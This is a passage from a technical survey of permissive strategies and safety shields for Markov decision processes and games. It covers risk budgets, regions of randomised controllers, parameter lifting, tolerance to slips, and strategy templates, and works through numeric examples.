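| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 19,941 s |

Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the agent, although its average score still rose. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%. These simple agents observed only a few features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, so a stronger learner might have gained less.

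### How small risks add up

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still violate the specification with high probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with a limit of 0.2 on the probability of failure. The agent makes two decisions. At each, it can continue safely or take a risky action that fails immediately with probability 0.1. A final step then fails with probability 0.1, whatever the agent chose earlier.

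At either decision, the safe action has a risk of 0.1, all from the final step. The risky action has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the risky action passes both times, because half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. An agent that takes it twice fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is over the limit of 0.2. The risky action would also pass both times if its risk were compared directly with the limit, since 0.19 is below 0.2. With ten such decisions instead of two, the probability of failure could reach 0.69.

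Each action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards. Tang and colleagues warned against this shortcut for treatment choices.

Adjusting δ does not solve the problem, because no value of δ gives either of the two maximal multi-strategies. In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, actions a and c are each 1.5 times as risky as the safer alternative. The shield therefore blocks both if δ is above 2/3, and otherwise allows both, with a worst case of 0.36.

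Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter rule that assumes the worst later choices instead of the best. This would guarantee that the limit is met, but it could leave the agent with no allowed action in some states.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

A shield can avoid this problem by tracking risk. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give each state a budget, which is the highest probability of failure the agent may still incur from there. When the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, cannot exceed the current budget, and no state's budget can be below the lowest probability of failure achievable from that state.

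In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, the agent starts with a budget of 0.3. If it chooses a, it reaches s1 with probability 0.6, so it can assign s1 a budget of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. In s1, c has a risk of 0.6 and d has a risk of 0.4, so the agent may choose each half the time. This is the policy that earned 1.3. If the agent chooses b, it can assign s1 a budget of 0.75 and use c freely.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the extended model meets the limit. The best of them comes as close to the best safe policy as the accuracy of the computed risks allows. The extension makes learning harder, because the budget can take any value in a range, which turns a finite MDP into an infinite one, and because the agent must also learn how to divide its budget.

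### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

Heck and colleagues prove that memory cannot resolve every conflict, using a process that moves at random to one of two states, each with probability one half. In both states, the agent can choose a safe action or an unsafe one that leads to the bad state for certain, and the probability of reaching the bad state may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one of the two states meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always reaches the bad state.

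A shield can observe only the state that the process has reached, not what the agent would have done in the other. Allowing the fatal action in both states is unsafe, but blocking it in either one rules out a safe policy. The conflict between a and c was different because both choices lie on the same path, so a shield can record the first and use it when the second comes up. Budgets avoid this problem by making the agent divide its risk between the states before the next state is known.

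Heck and colleagues study several compromises:

- An optimistic shield adds up the risk taken so far and assumes the safest behaviour on all other paths. It allows every safe policy, but some unsafe ones as well.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour on other paths. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed hardly more than a shield that permits only the safest actions.
- A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Such a shield always exists, and usually there are many.

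To approach a saturated shield, the method starts with only the safest actions and adds choices from a log one at a time, keeping each one if the worst case stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful one later. The method can work during operation, but it may add choices only between runs. Adding them during a run could allow the fatal action in whichever state came up, and the agent could then take it in both states.

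They compared the shields on several models. The following results are for a simulated delivery drone with a limit of 0.2. Its agent ignored safety and, without a shield, failed with probability 0.24.

| Shield | Actions allowed | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| only the safest actions | 21% | 0 |
| local test with a fixed margin | 100% | 0.240 |
| built from a log, with memory | 66% | 0.200 |
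| built during operation, with memory | 54% | 0.160 |
| built from a log, memoryless | 24% | 0.054 |

The local test here used a difference in risk instead of a ratio. On many of the models, it either blocked nothing or allowed only the safest actions. Giving the shield memory nearly tripled the share of allowed actions for the drone, but on a power-management model the memoryless shield sometimes allowed more. Shields built from logs need a lot of data, usually around 40,000 construction steps, to come close to their final level.

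### What a strict shield costs the learner

A strict shield does not have to slow learning if the task allows the agent to be cautious. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent on a slippery grid with lava, trained with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

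A strict shield is a bigger problem if it has to improve with experience. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities, so its shield relies on estimates from the data collected. With little data, a cautious shield blocks many actions. But the agent can only learn that a blocked action is safe by trying it, so a shield that is too strict at the start may stay too strict. Their remedies include judging each uncertain action by its most favourable estimate, which gives the agent more data but exposes it to more danger.

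Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it when progress resumes. This can help an agent whose shield is blocking its progress, but the rule does not limit how much risk the agent takes while δ is lowered.

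## 2017 and 2018: regions of randomised controllers and the size of a tolerated change

A multi-strategy allows or blocks each action but doesn't limit how often the controller plays an allowed one. A region of randomised controllers instead gives a range for the probability of each action, for example at most one half for action c in a given state. If every controller in the region meets the specification, the region is a permissive strategy, and its width shows how far the probabilities can shift. Junges and colleagues proposed such regions in their 2017 preprint on finite-state controllers, published in 2018.

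### Margins for shifted probabilities

In the MDP with the limit of 0.3, suppose the controller plays a with probability p in s0 and c with probability q in s1. It reaches s1 with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, and from there it reaches the bad state with probability 0.4 + 0.2q. The risk is therefore

(0.4 + 0.2p)(0.4 + 0.2q).

Each pair (p, q) is one memoryless controller, a point in a square with sides of length 1. A region is a rectangle in this square. The risk rises with both p and q, so the riskiest controller in a rectangle has the highest p and the highest q. If that controller meets the specification, every other controller in the rectangle does too.

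| Range for p | Range for q | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 0 to about 0.74 | 0 to about 0.74 | 0.30 |

The first row is the multi-strategy that allows a, b and d. The second row also lets the controller play c on up to half of its visits to s1, so it contains the policy that earns 1.3, which no sound multi-strategy contains. The last row is the largest safe square that starts from zero. Its side t satisfies (0.4 + 0.2t)² = 0.3, so t = (√0.3 − 0.4)/0.2 ≈ 0.74.

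Safe controllers fill about 87% of the unit square, but the largest safe rectangle, in the last row of the table, fills only 55%. The conflict between a and c again causes the gap, because every rectangle contains the combination of its highest p and highest q. An engineer can certify several rectangles, though, and a controller with fixed probabilities only has to lie in one of them. The last three rectangles in the table together fill 81% of the square.

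A policy's risk is a poor guide to its margin here too. The policy a, d has a risk of 0.24, and q can rise from 0 to 0.5 before the policy breaks the limit. A controller that plays each action half the time has nearly the same risk, 0.25, but tolerates a simultaneous rise of only about 0.24 in p and q.

A controller can also gain a margin while losing little reward. The policy that earns 1.3 has no margin, because it lies at the corner of the region in the second row. If the controller plays c on 40% of its visits to s1 instead of 50%, it earns 1.24, and q can be wrong by ten percentage points. This lowers the reward by 0.06, whereas keeping to a sound multi-strategy lowers it by 0.3.

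### Controllers that see only part of the state

Junges and colleagues developed their proposal for a harder setting, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which every state has an observation and the controller receives only that observation, not the state itself. For instance, a robot whose sensors detect only the nearest walls can't distinguish two similar corridors. States with the same observation offer the same actions, and the controller has to treat them alike unless it has stored information that distinguishes them.

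A finite-state controller has a fixed number k of memory nodes. At each step it draws an action, with probabilities that depend on its current node and what it observes. It then draws its next node, with probabilities that may also depend on the action. With k = 1 it is memoryless.

Memory is limited because the best controller for a POMDP may need infinite memory, and no algorithm can decide in general whether any controller meets a given specification. Even finding a memoryless controller that meets a specification is NP-hard. Randomising can make up for some of the missing memory. For example, a robot that always turns left in two corridors that look alike may circle forever, but it eventually gets out if it sometimes turns right at random.

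### How unknown probabilities become parameters

Junges and colleagues represent all controllers with k memory nodes by a single parametric Markov chain, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are formulas in unknown parameters. The construction has four steps:

1. Pair every state of the POMDP with every memory node. These pairs are the states of the chain.
2. For each observation and node, introduce one parameter for the probability of each action except the last, which gets whatever probability remains.
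3. Do the same for the choice of the next node.
4. For each transition, multiply the probability of the action, the probability of its outcome and the probability of the next node, and add up the results over all actions.

Suppose the controller is in node 1 and plays an action with probability p. The action leads to some state x with probability 0.6, and the controller then stays in node 1 with probability q. This action contributes 0.6pq to the probability of moving to x while staying in node 1. With p = q = 0.5, that is 0.15. The controller must use the same p and q in every other state with the same observation.

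Junges and colleagues prove that every admissible choice of parameter values gives the Markov chain of some controller with k nodes, and that every such controller arises in this way. A set of controllers therefore corresponds to a set of parameter values, and a range for each parameter gives a region. They also prove the converse that every chain whose transition probabilities are each a constant, a parameter p, or 1 − p comes from a POMDP with the same number of states. Finding a controller and finding parameter values are therefore equally hard, and tools for one problem work on the other.

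The number of parameters grows with the square of k, the number of nodes in the controller. In a grid world with 17 states and three observations, a memoryless controller had 3 parameters, and controllers with two, four and eight nodes had 15, 63 and 255.

### Guessing a region, then proving it

The proposed method for finding a permissive region has two steps. The first is to find several controllers that meet the specification and take a region that contains them but no controller known to violate it. The second is to prove that every controller in the region meets the specification.

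The running example shows why the proof is necessary. The controllers with (p, q) = (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both have a risk of exactly 0.3, but the smallest rectangle around them also contains (1, 1), with a risk of 0.36. Just under half of that rectangle is safe, so a few samples from it could all meet the limit by chance. Junges and colleagues left methods for choosing good candidate regions to future work.

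Their experiments measure how long it takes to find one controller that meets a threshold, to prove that none does, and to compute a formula for the result in terms of the parameters. They do not test permissive regions. They used a 30-minute time limit and seven benchmark problems with 16 to 4,885 states.

Finding a controller was often fast. On the largest problem, called Crypt, the search took 18 seconds to find a controller that succeeds with probability 0.249, while two established POMDP solvers ran out of memory or time. Those solvers have a harder task, because they look for the best controller with unlimited memory. Giving the controller a little memory often helped a great deal. In a loading and unloading problem, the best memoryless controller found met a cost limit of 82.5, while one with two memory nodes met a limit of 10.6, close to the optimum of 10.5.

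A proof that no controller can beat a threshold must cover all parameter values, so it needs the same methods as the second step of the proposal. The table compares the thresholds in these proofs with the tightest threshold that a memoryless controller met.

| Problem | Measure | Tightest threshold met | Proved out of reach | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading and unloading | cost | 82.5 | 82 | under 1 s |
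| Grid | cost | 5.5 | 5 | under 1 s |
| Network | cost | 10 | 5 | 8 s |
| Maze | cost | 25 | 10 | 3 s |
| Crypt | success probability | 0.249 | 0.25 | 2 s |
| Slippery grid | success probability | 0.928 | 0.94 | 5 s |

The gap is under 2% for half of these problems, but a factor of two or more for the network and the maze. With more memory, a proof for the loading problem with eight nodes took one second, but one for the maze with two nodes ran out of time.

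A formula for the risk would be enough to answer every question about margins, as it is in the running example, but it is rarely practical for larger models. For a memoryless controller in the network problem, the formula took 464 seconds to compute and had roughly a million terms.

### Parameter lifting

All but one of these proofs used parameter lifting, a method that Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*. Their opening example is the chance of throwing heads and then tails with a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. Similarly, suppose a controller cannot tell two successive states apart, and in both it plays a with probability p and b otherwise. If something bad happens when it plays a and then b, the risk is p(1 − p).

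Let p lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The highest risk is 0.25, at p = 0.5. Trying only the two ends of the range would miss it, because both give 0.24. Lifting avoids this mistake as follows:

- It gives each state its own copy of the parameter, so the risk becomes p₁(1 − p₂). This can only raise the maximum, since the two copies may still be equal.
- It tries only the endpoints for each copy. The worst combination is p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, which gives 0.36.
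- If this bound is too high to prove the specification, it splits the range and checks each part separately. Splitting at 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 in both halves.

Once each state has its own copy of the parameter, it is enough to check the endpoints of each parameter's range, even in models with loops. When only one state's parameter varies, let f be the probability of reaching the target from that state without returning to it, and g the probability of returning to it before reaching the target. The overall probability P of reaching the target from that state satisfies P = f + gP, so P = f/(1 − g). Both f and g are linear in the parameter. A ratio of two linear functions is monotonic on any range where the denominator is never zero, so P is highest at an endpoint.

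The chain becomes an ordinary MDP in which each state has a finite set of actions, one for every combination of endpoints. Proving a region safe then requires the same worst-case calculation as checking a multi-strategy.

The calculation is exact if no parameter occurs in more than one state, as is always the case when a memoryless controller observes the full state, including in the MDP with the limit of 0.3. Any looseness comes from parameters shared between states, and loops can make it worse. In another example, the process starts in state u with probability x and otherwise in state v. From u it moves to v with probability y and otherwise reaches the target. From v it moves to u with probability y and otherwise fails. With x between 0.1 and 0.8 and y between 0.4 and 0.7, the highest probability of reaching the target is about 0.63. Lifting gives a bound of 47/60, or about 0.78, because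 it uses y = 0.4 in u and y = 0.7 in v.

Splitting the range narrows the gap but adds regions to check. Dividing the range of p into an even number n of equal parts gives a bound of 0.25 + 0.1/n on p(1 − p), so proving a limit of 0.26 takes ten parts. No number of parts is enough to prove a limit of exactly 0.25. If a model has k shared parameters and each needs ten parts, there are 10^k regions.

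Quatmann and colleagues' results reflect this. They split the space of parameter values into regions until they had classified 95% of it as safe or unsafe. A model of an anonymity protocol with 45 million states and two parameters took 49 minutes and required 119 regions. A vehicle model with 379 states took under a second with two parameters, but with four it required more than 600,000 regions and took about 15 minutes.

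### When the probabilities drift

The loose bound is useful because it covers controllers whose probabilities change during a run, as long as they stay within the region. In the lifted MDP, a policy may choose different endpoints on every visit to a state, and it can produce any probability in the range by randomising between them. For p(1 − p), a controller that plays a with probability 0.6 at first and 0.4 afterwards does have a risk of 0.36.

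The bound of 0.30 after splitting doesn't cover such a controller, because it assumes that p stays constant or at least within one half of the range. An engineer who wants to allow for a fixed error in the probabilities can use the split bound, but one who expects them to drift needs the bound for the whole region. The same applies to the three overlapping rectangles in the running example. In larger models with loops, certifying each rectangle separately wouldn't cover a controller that moves from one to another during a run.

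### Region checks from 2019 to 2026

*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019), a later work with the same main title, describes how the program Storm carries out these checks. Storm builds the lifted model once and changes only its numbers for each new region. It solves the model with floating-point arithmetic, then starts from this approximate solution to confirm the answer with exact fractions. This removes the rounding errors that can make a safety claim false.

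The 2022 survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* rates lifting as excellent when the dependencies between states matter little or when there are at most about 15 parameters. The grid controller with two memory nodes already has 15 parameters.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dependencies before lifting. In its example, the risk is p(1 − p)q, with p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.175, but the lifted bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294, and proving a limit of 0.2 by splitting the region takes at least six checks. The new method merges the two steps that depend on p into one step with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25 over the whole range. One check then gives a bound of 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. The merged step assumes that p is the same both times, so this bound no longer covers drift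 in p between the two steps.

Heck and colleagues tested the method on chains built from POMDP controllers, among others. It solved one of these, with 100 parameters, in two seconds using a single region. Without the merging, a version with five parameters took more than an hour. They also handle states with many actions, where a region such as "each action has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9" includes combinations that don't add up to 1. The number of endpoint combinations the original method needs doubles with each parameter in a state, and it ran out of memory on a test model with 23 such parameters. The new method solved versions with up to 31 in under a second.

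Every region verified in this way is a set of controllers that all meet a threshold, and so is a permissive strategy as defined in 2017. But the experiments fixed the region first and then set a threshold just beyond the most extreme value that a search had found in it. An engineer usually starts with a fixed threshold and wants a large region. Verifying a region also remains hard in the worst case. Heck and colleagues note that it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has no real root.

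Two papers from 2026 extend region checks to other models. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* covers systems with random delays and deadlines. All its benchmark checks were conclusive, most within a second. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* gives certificates for whole regions in models with infinitely many states. It distinguishes requirements that some policy must meet for every parameter value from requirements that all policies must meet. The second kind applies the soundness condition for multi-strategies across a region.

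Sampling scales better but proves less. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, solve the model at randomly chosen parameter values and fit a polynomial to the results. With high confidence, the polynomial is accurate to within a known error everywhere except on a small share of the region. The theorem behind this, as Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) state it in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, asks for

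(2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + m + 1)

samples, where ε is the share of exceptions, η the probability that the guarantee fails and m the number of coefficients. With ε = 0.01, η = 0.001 and a polynomial of degree two, this is 2,782 samples for two parameters and 14,782 for ten. The second 2026 work also warns that the plain fit can generalise poorly at these sample sizes, and its experiments use a modified fit without the guarantee.

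The exceptions are a serious weakness for robustness. In the running example, a square with side 0.78 contains controllers with a risk of up to 0.309, but those over the limit occupy only about 0.6% of its area, so a guarantee that allows 1% exceptions could not rule them out. Exceptions near a corner matter most, because the controller ends up there if all its probabilities are wrong in the same direction.

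Sampling is better suited to the first step of the 2017 proposal. In *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026) write that tools which search the parameter space symbolically rarely scale beyond dozens of parameters. Their method uses simulated runs to estimate in which direction to change the parameters, without building the full model. It can find a good controller in models too large for exact methods, but it doesn't prove anything about nearby controllers.

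### Slips outside the allowed set

A controller may also play a blocked action by mistake. Suppose that it follows a sound multi-strategy over a run of at most H steps, but at each step it leaves the allowed set with probability at most δ, whatever happened before. Its risk then exceeds the worst-case value of the multi-strategy by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^H.

This follows from comparing the controller with a second one that makes the same choices and sees the same random outcomes until the first slip, but plays only allowed actions from the first slip on. The second controller is compliant, so its risk is at most the worst-case value. The two runs can differ only if a slip occurs. The probability of no slip in H steps is at least (1 − δ)^H, so the first controller can do worse than the second with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^H.

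For the multi-strategy that allows a, b and d, the worst case is 0.24, so the slips may add up to 0.06. With H = 2, the bound permits a δ of about 0.03. The exact limit is far higher, because the only blocked action is c, and the second row of the table of regions shows that the controller may play c on half of its visits to s1.

The bound is so cautious because it counts every slip as leading to the bad state. In this MDP, playing c instead of d raises the risk from s1 by only 0.2, and the process reaches s1 at most 60% of the time. The permitted slip rate also shrinks as the run gets longer, and for 100 steps with the same slack of 0.06 it is about 0.0006. The bound's advantage is that it can be computed without knowing what the blocked actions do.

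The pessimism is sometimes justified. In the earlier loop, where the controller can stay or move to a target, a controller with any positive probability of moving is certain to reach the target eventually. If the target is a bad state and there is no time limit, no slip rate above zero is tolerable.

### Putting the slips into the model

An engineer who knows the effects of the blocked actions can calculate the tolerance exactly by including the slips in the MDP. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) do this in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*. The name comes from game theory, where a player with a "trembling hand" sometimes makes an unintended move. For each state and intended action, the model gives the probability of every action the agent may play, such as 0.9 for the intended action and 0.04 and 0.06 for two others. The new MDP combines the outcomes of these actions, weighted by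 their probabilities, and a standard algorithm finds the policy most likely to reach the goal despite the slips.

Yu and colleagues also treat environments that react in unpredictable ways. After chance has determined which action the agent really plays, the environment picks the worst of that action's possible outcomes. The value of a state is then

V(s) = max over a of Σ (probability that a turns into a′) × min V(s′),

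where the sum runs over the actions a′ and the minimum over the states s′ that a′ can lead to. In their test, a robot builds an arch from up to six blocks, sometimes moves the wrong block or puts one in the wrong place, and works next to a person who may interfere a limited number of times. With five blocks, raising that number from three to eight increased the solution time from 46 to 347 seconds. They report model sizes and computing times, but not how much more often the arch gets built than under a plan that ignores slips.

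Their result is one best policy, not a permissive strategy, but the two ideas combine easily. An engineer who knows only an upper limit δ on the slip rate can assume that the worst available action replaces the allowed one with probability δ, and calculate the worst case over all allowed actions as usual. For a, b and d, this gives 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.2δ), which is at most 0.3 as long as δ is at most 0.5.

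If the multi-strategy allows only b and d, slips can do harm in both states. The worst case is (0.4 + 0.2δ)², so the slip rate δ can be at most about 0.74, the side of the largest safe square. Allowing a as well gives the controller a choice in s0 but lowers the tolerable slip rate to 0.5. Both the choice and the tolerance use up the same slack of 0.14 between the safest policy and the limit.

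## 2023 to 2026: rules about repeated choices in place of fixed action sets

A fixed list of allowed actions works poorly for goals that the controller must eventually reach. In the earlier loop, where the controller can stay in s0 or move to s1, a sound list must forbid staying, and any limit that a counter places on the number of stays could be raised by one and still be sound. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) avoids both problems by restricting how often the controller makes a choice over the whole run.

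They work with games without chance and describe a set of winning policies by a strategy template, which has three kinds of rule:

- The controller never takes an unsafe move.
- It takes a co-live move only finitely often.
- If the run keeps returning to a state where a move from a live group starts, the controller takes some move from that group infinitely often.

In the loop, the template marks staying as co-live. The controller may then stay any fixed number of times, or until some event that is certain to happen. The policies that follow this rule are exactly those that reach s1. No multi-strategy can describe this set, because one that always allows another stay also allows staying forever.

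The rule is hard to monitor, however. A controller that has stayed a million times has not yet broken it, so a monitor can never report a violation. The rule also sets no deadline, so an engineer who needs the robot to arrive within an hour must add that requirement separately.

Live groups cover recurring tasks. In one example from Anand and colleagues, the controller can stay in state a or move to b, c or d, and it has to visit c or d again and again. From b, the environment can send it straight back to a, so a memoryless multi-strategy must block both staying and the move to b. The template puts the moves to c and d in a live group and leaves the other two unrestricted, so the controller can use them as often as it likes between visits to c or d.

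Live groups can still exclude winning policies. Suppose the only states are a, b and d, the controller has to keep visiting d, and the environment moves from b to either a or d. The controller wins if it always tries b first and goes to d itself only when the environment sends it back to a. But if the environment always moves from b to d, the controller never takes the live move from a to d, so its policy doesn't follow the template.

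### Computing and combining templates

For a goal that must recur, the algorithm first finds the states from which the controller can win and marks every move that leaves them as unsafe. It then works backwards from the goal:

1. It finds all states from which the run must reach the goal, whatever either side does.
2. It finds the controller's states with a move into this set, and makes those moves a live group.
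3. It adds these states to the goal and repeats the process until it has covered every winning state.

For parity games, Anand and colleagues adapt a standard recursive algorithm to collect the rules as it runs. Its worst-case running time is the same as for finding a single policy, a large advantage over minimising penalties in stochastic games, which is NP-hard. However, the resulting template is not guaranteed to be the most permissive one.

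To combine two requirements, the method computes a template for each and applies all the rules together. This works if every state keeps at least one move that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and every state with moves in a live group keeps at least one such move in that group. If some states conflict with these conditions, the method adds a requirement that the run eventually stops visiting them and computes the templates again.

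This repair can discard a valid solution. In the example with states a to d, suppose one requirement is to visit b only finitely often, and the other is satisfied either by visiting b infinitely often or by eventually staying in state a forever. Staying in state a satisfies both. But the template for the second requirement includes a live group of moves towards b, and the template for the first marks the same moves as co-live. The method then requires the controller to leave state a permanently and finds no winning states, although every state is winning.

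Anand and colleagues tested how often this happens with their program PeSTel. They took games from a competition for synthesis software and either converted the games' requirements into several simpler ones or added random requirements. The table compares PeSTel with GenZiel, an exact solver.

| Test | Games | Mean time, PeSTel | Mean time, GenZiel | PeSTel faster in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted requirements, all at once | 200 | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% of games |
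| Random requirements, all at once | over 1,400 | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% of games |
| Random requirements, one at a time | over 1,400 | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% of games |

PeSTel found every winning state in all the games it finished. With a ten-second limit, it ran out of time on one game when the requirements came together and on two when they came one at a time, while GenZiel always finished. When all the requirements are known in advance, PeSTel is faster on most games but slower on average, because it takes a long time to detect when a game has no winning states. Its advantage is clearer when requirements arrive later, since GenZiel must solve the whole game again after each one. Random requirements may clash less often, or in different ways, than those an engineer would add to a real system.

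### When moves become unavailable

Templates also help when a move fails. If the move from a to d fails, the controller can go from a to c instead, because both moves are in the same live group. In general, the controller marks the failed moves as unsafe and checks for conflicts, which takes time proportional to the number of moves. If there is a conflict, it deletes the failed moves and solves the game again. This procedure finds a winning policy whenever one still exists.

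A controller needs less protection against moves that fail only intermittently. Suppose that whenever a run visits a state infinitely often, each unreliable move there is available on infinitely many of those visits. The controller can then wait for a live move to become available again, as long as every state has at least one reliable move that is neither unsafe nor co-live.

Anand and colleagues tested more than 200 games by disabling moves at random. Even with 30% of the moves disabled, most games had no conflict, and the rest had conflicts in very few states. An engineer could protect those states with extra hardware. But a broken motor would disable every move that uses it, so real failures could be more concentrated than random ones.

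### Winning with probability one

*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends templates to games with chance. A policy wins with probability one if, whatever the environment does, the runs that violate the requirement have total probability zero, though such runs may still exist. For example, if a door opens with probability 0.5 at each attempt, a robot could fail forever, but the probability of n failures in a row is 0.5^n, which tends to zero.

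Their method replaces each random state with a small game between the controller and the environment. The new game has no randomness, and a policy that wins it translates into one that wins the original game with probability one. The method computes a template for the new game, then removes the rules that concern only the added states. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games*, a longer journal version from 2025, adds templates for winning with probability above zero.

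*Follow the STARs* (2025) uses such templates as shields for learned policies. It starts from an MDP and guarantees that the requirement holds on every run if the designer treats random outcomes as an opponent's moves, or with probability one if the designer treats them as chance. For the robot at the door, a winning policy exists only under the second option.

To act on a template, the controller needs a concrete policy. Anand and colleagues delete the unsafe and co-live moves and alternate between the rest. Phalakarn and colleagues choose moves at random, with weights that start at 1. Each time the controller uses a co-live move, it multiplies that move's weight by a factor α below 1. In the loop with α = 0.5, the controller stays at least once with probability 1/2, at least twice with probability 1/6 and at least three times with probability 1/30.

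They conclude that the controller uses a co-live move infinitely often with probability zero. This is true in the loop but not in general. Suppose the controller can stay in state x or make a detour to y, which leads back to x, and the requirement is to visit y only finitely often. After ten detours, the chance of another is 1 in 1,025 at each visit to x. This chance stays the same until the controller makes another detour, which is certain to happen because the run keeps returning to x. The same holds after every detour, so the policy violates the requirement with probability one.

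The procedure would work in this example if it reduced the weight at every visit to x, even when the controller makes no detour. The expected number of detours would then be below 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the probability of infinitely many detours would be zero.

*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) covers games where both players choose at the same time. It uses a similar sum for live moves, adding up their probabilities over all visits to a state and checking whether the total is infinite. These templates also leave out some winning policies, and the paper gives examples that fail the check.

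### Why a threshold such as 0.9 is harder

Whether the controller can win with probability one depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on the exact transition probabilities. A move is unsafe if it can lead to a state from which the controller can no longer win with probability one. As in a safety game, allowing one safe move never makes another unsafe.

With a threshold of 0.9, the controller may take some risk, but only a limited number of times. Suppose each stay in the loop has a 1% chance of breaking the robot for good. The robot reaches s1 with probability 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904 after ten stays, but only 0.99^11 ≈ 0.895 after eleven. The controller may therefore stay at most ten times, a rule that a template cannot express. Marking staying as unsafe rules out the ten sound policies that stay at least once. Marking it as co-live allows any finite number of stays, which admits infinitely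 many unsound policies.

Baier and colleagues handle thresholds by splitting the requirement in two. The controller must stay inside a safe region of the game with probability at least 0.9. It must also, with probability one, either leave this region or meet the original requirement. Together these conditions guarantee the original requirement with probability at least 0.9. A certificate with one number per state covers the first condition, and a template covers the second.

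In their example, a robot starts at one of two locations, each with probability 0.5, and has to reach a factory. From either location it can take a safe path or a risky one, on which it gets stuck with probability 0.5. At the factory, it must keep maintaining the machines and may enter a high-radiation area only finitely often.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75. The robot can use the risky path at one location, which gives a success probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but not at both, which gives 0.5. A certificate that assigns 1 to the first location and 0.5 to the second lets the robot choose freely only at the second. Swapping the numbers gives an equally good certificate, so an engineer still has to decide where to allow the risky path. The template handles the radiation area, where any finite number of visits gives the same probability of success.

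Every policy this combination describes meets the threshold, but it leaves out some policies that also do. Baier and colleagues use a heuristic to find certificates that leave a lot of choice. If the controller must achieve the highest possible probability from every state, the combination contains only optimal policies and always contains at least one.

### Energy levels and other costs

Some budgets, such as energy, are easier to handle than a budget of risk because the controller can observe how much remains. In *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) study games in which moves use or restore energy and the level must never fall below zero. For each move, they compute the lowest energy level at which the controller can take it and still be sure of meeting this requirement. If reaching a charger takes 3 units through a corridor and 6 by a detour, a robot with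 4 units may use only the corridor, and one with 8 may use either.

When the requirement is never to run out of energy, these templates contain every winning policy. This fits the result of Bernet and colleagues on safety games, because never running out is a safety requirement once the energy level is part of the state. When the requirement concerns the long-run average of gains and losses, the templates contain every winning policy with finite memory. In both cases, the computing time is at most proportional to the product of the number of states, the number of moves and the largest gain or loss.

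In *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, an extended version of their 2023 conference paper, Brihaye and Goeminne study how much freedom a controller gives up to keep its costs low, which none of these templates measures. They consider multi-strategies in games without chance. They note that permissiveness can be compared by the behaviours allowed or by penalties for blocked moves. They use penalties and weigh them against the cost of reaching the goal.

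In their example, the lowest cost the controller can guarantee is 6, and guaranteeing it incurs a penalty of at least 12. Ten of the 12 points come from blocking a single detour shortly before the goal. Allowing the detour lowers the penalty to 2 but raises the worst-case cost to 16. Allowing every move would reduce the penalty to 0, but the run could then circle forever without reaching the goal.

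To find such trade-offs, they build a game with two costs, the route's cost and the penalty, where each move stands for a set of allowed moves in the original game. Deciding whether a multi-strategy can keep both within given limits is PSPACE-complete, whereas Bouyer and colleagues could minimise the penalty alone in polynomial time. With two limits, the controller may need to remember the route's cost so far. If that cost is low, the controller can leave a later detour open, but if it is high, the controller may have to block the detour and accept the penalty.

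The problem becomes easier if the engineer ranks the two aims, for example by minimizing the cost first and then the penalty at that cost. The multi-strategy then needs no memory, and deciding whether one reaches a given target is in NP. In the example, ranking cost first gives the multi-strategy with cost 6 and penalty 12, and ranking penalty first gives the one with cost 16 and penalty 2. An engineer who wants to see all the best compromises before choosing can compute them in exponential time.

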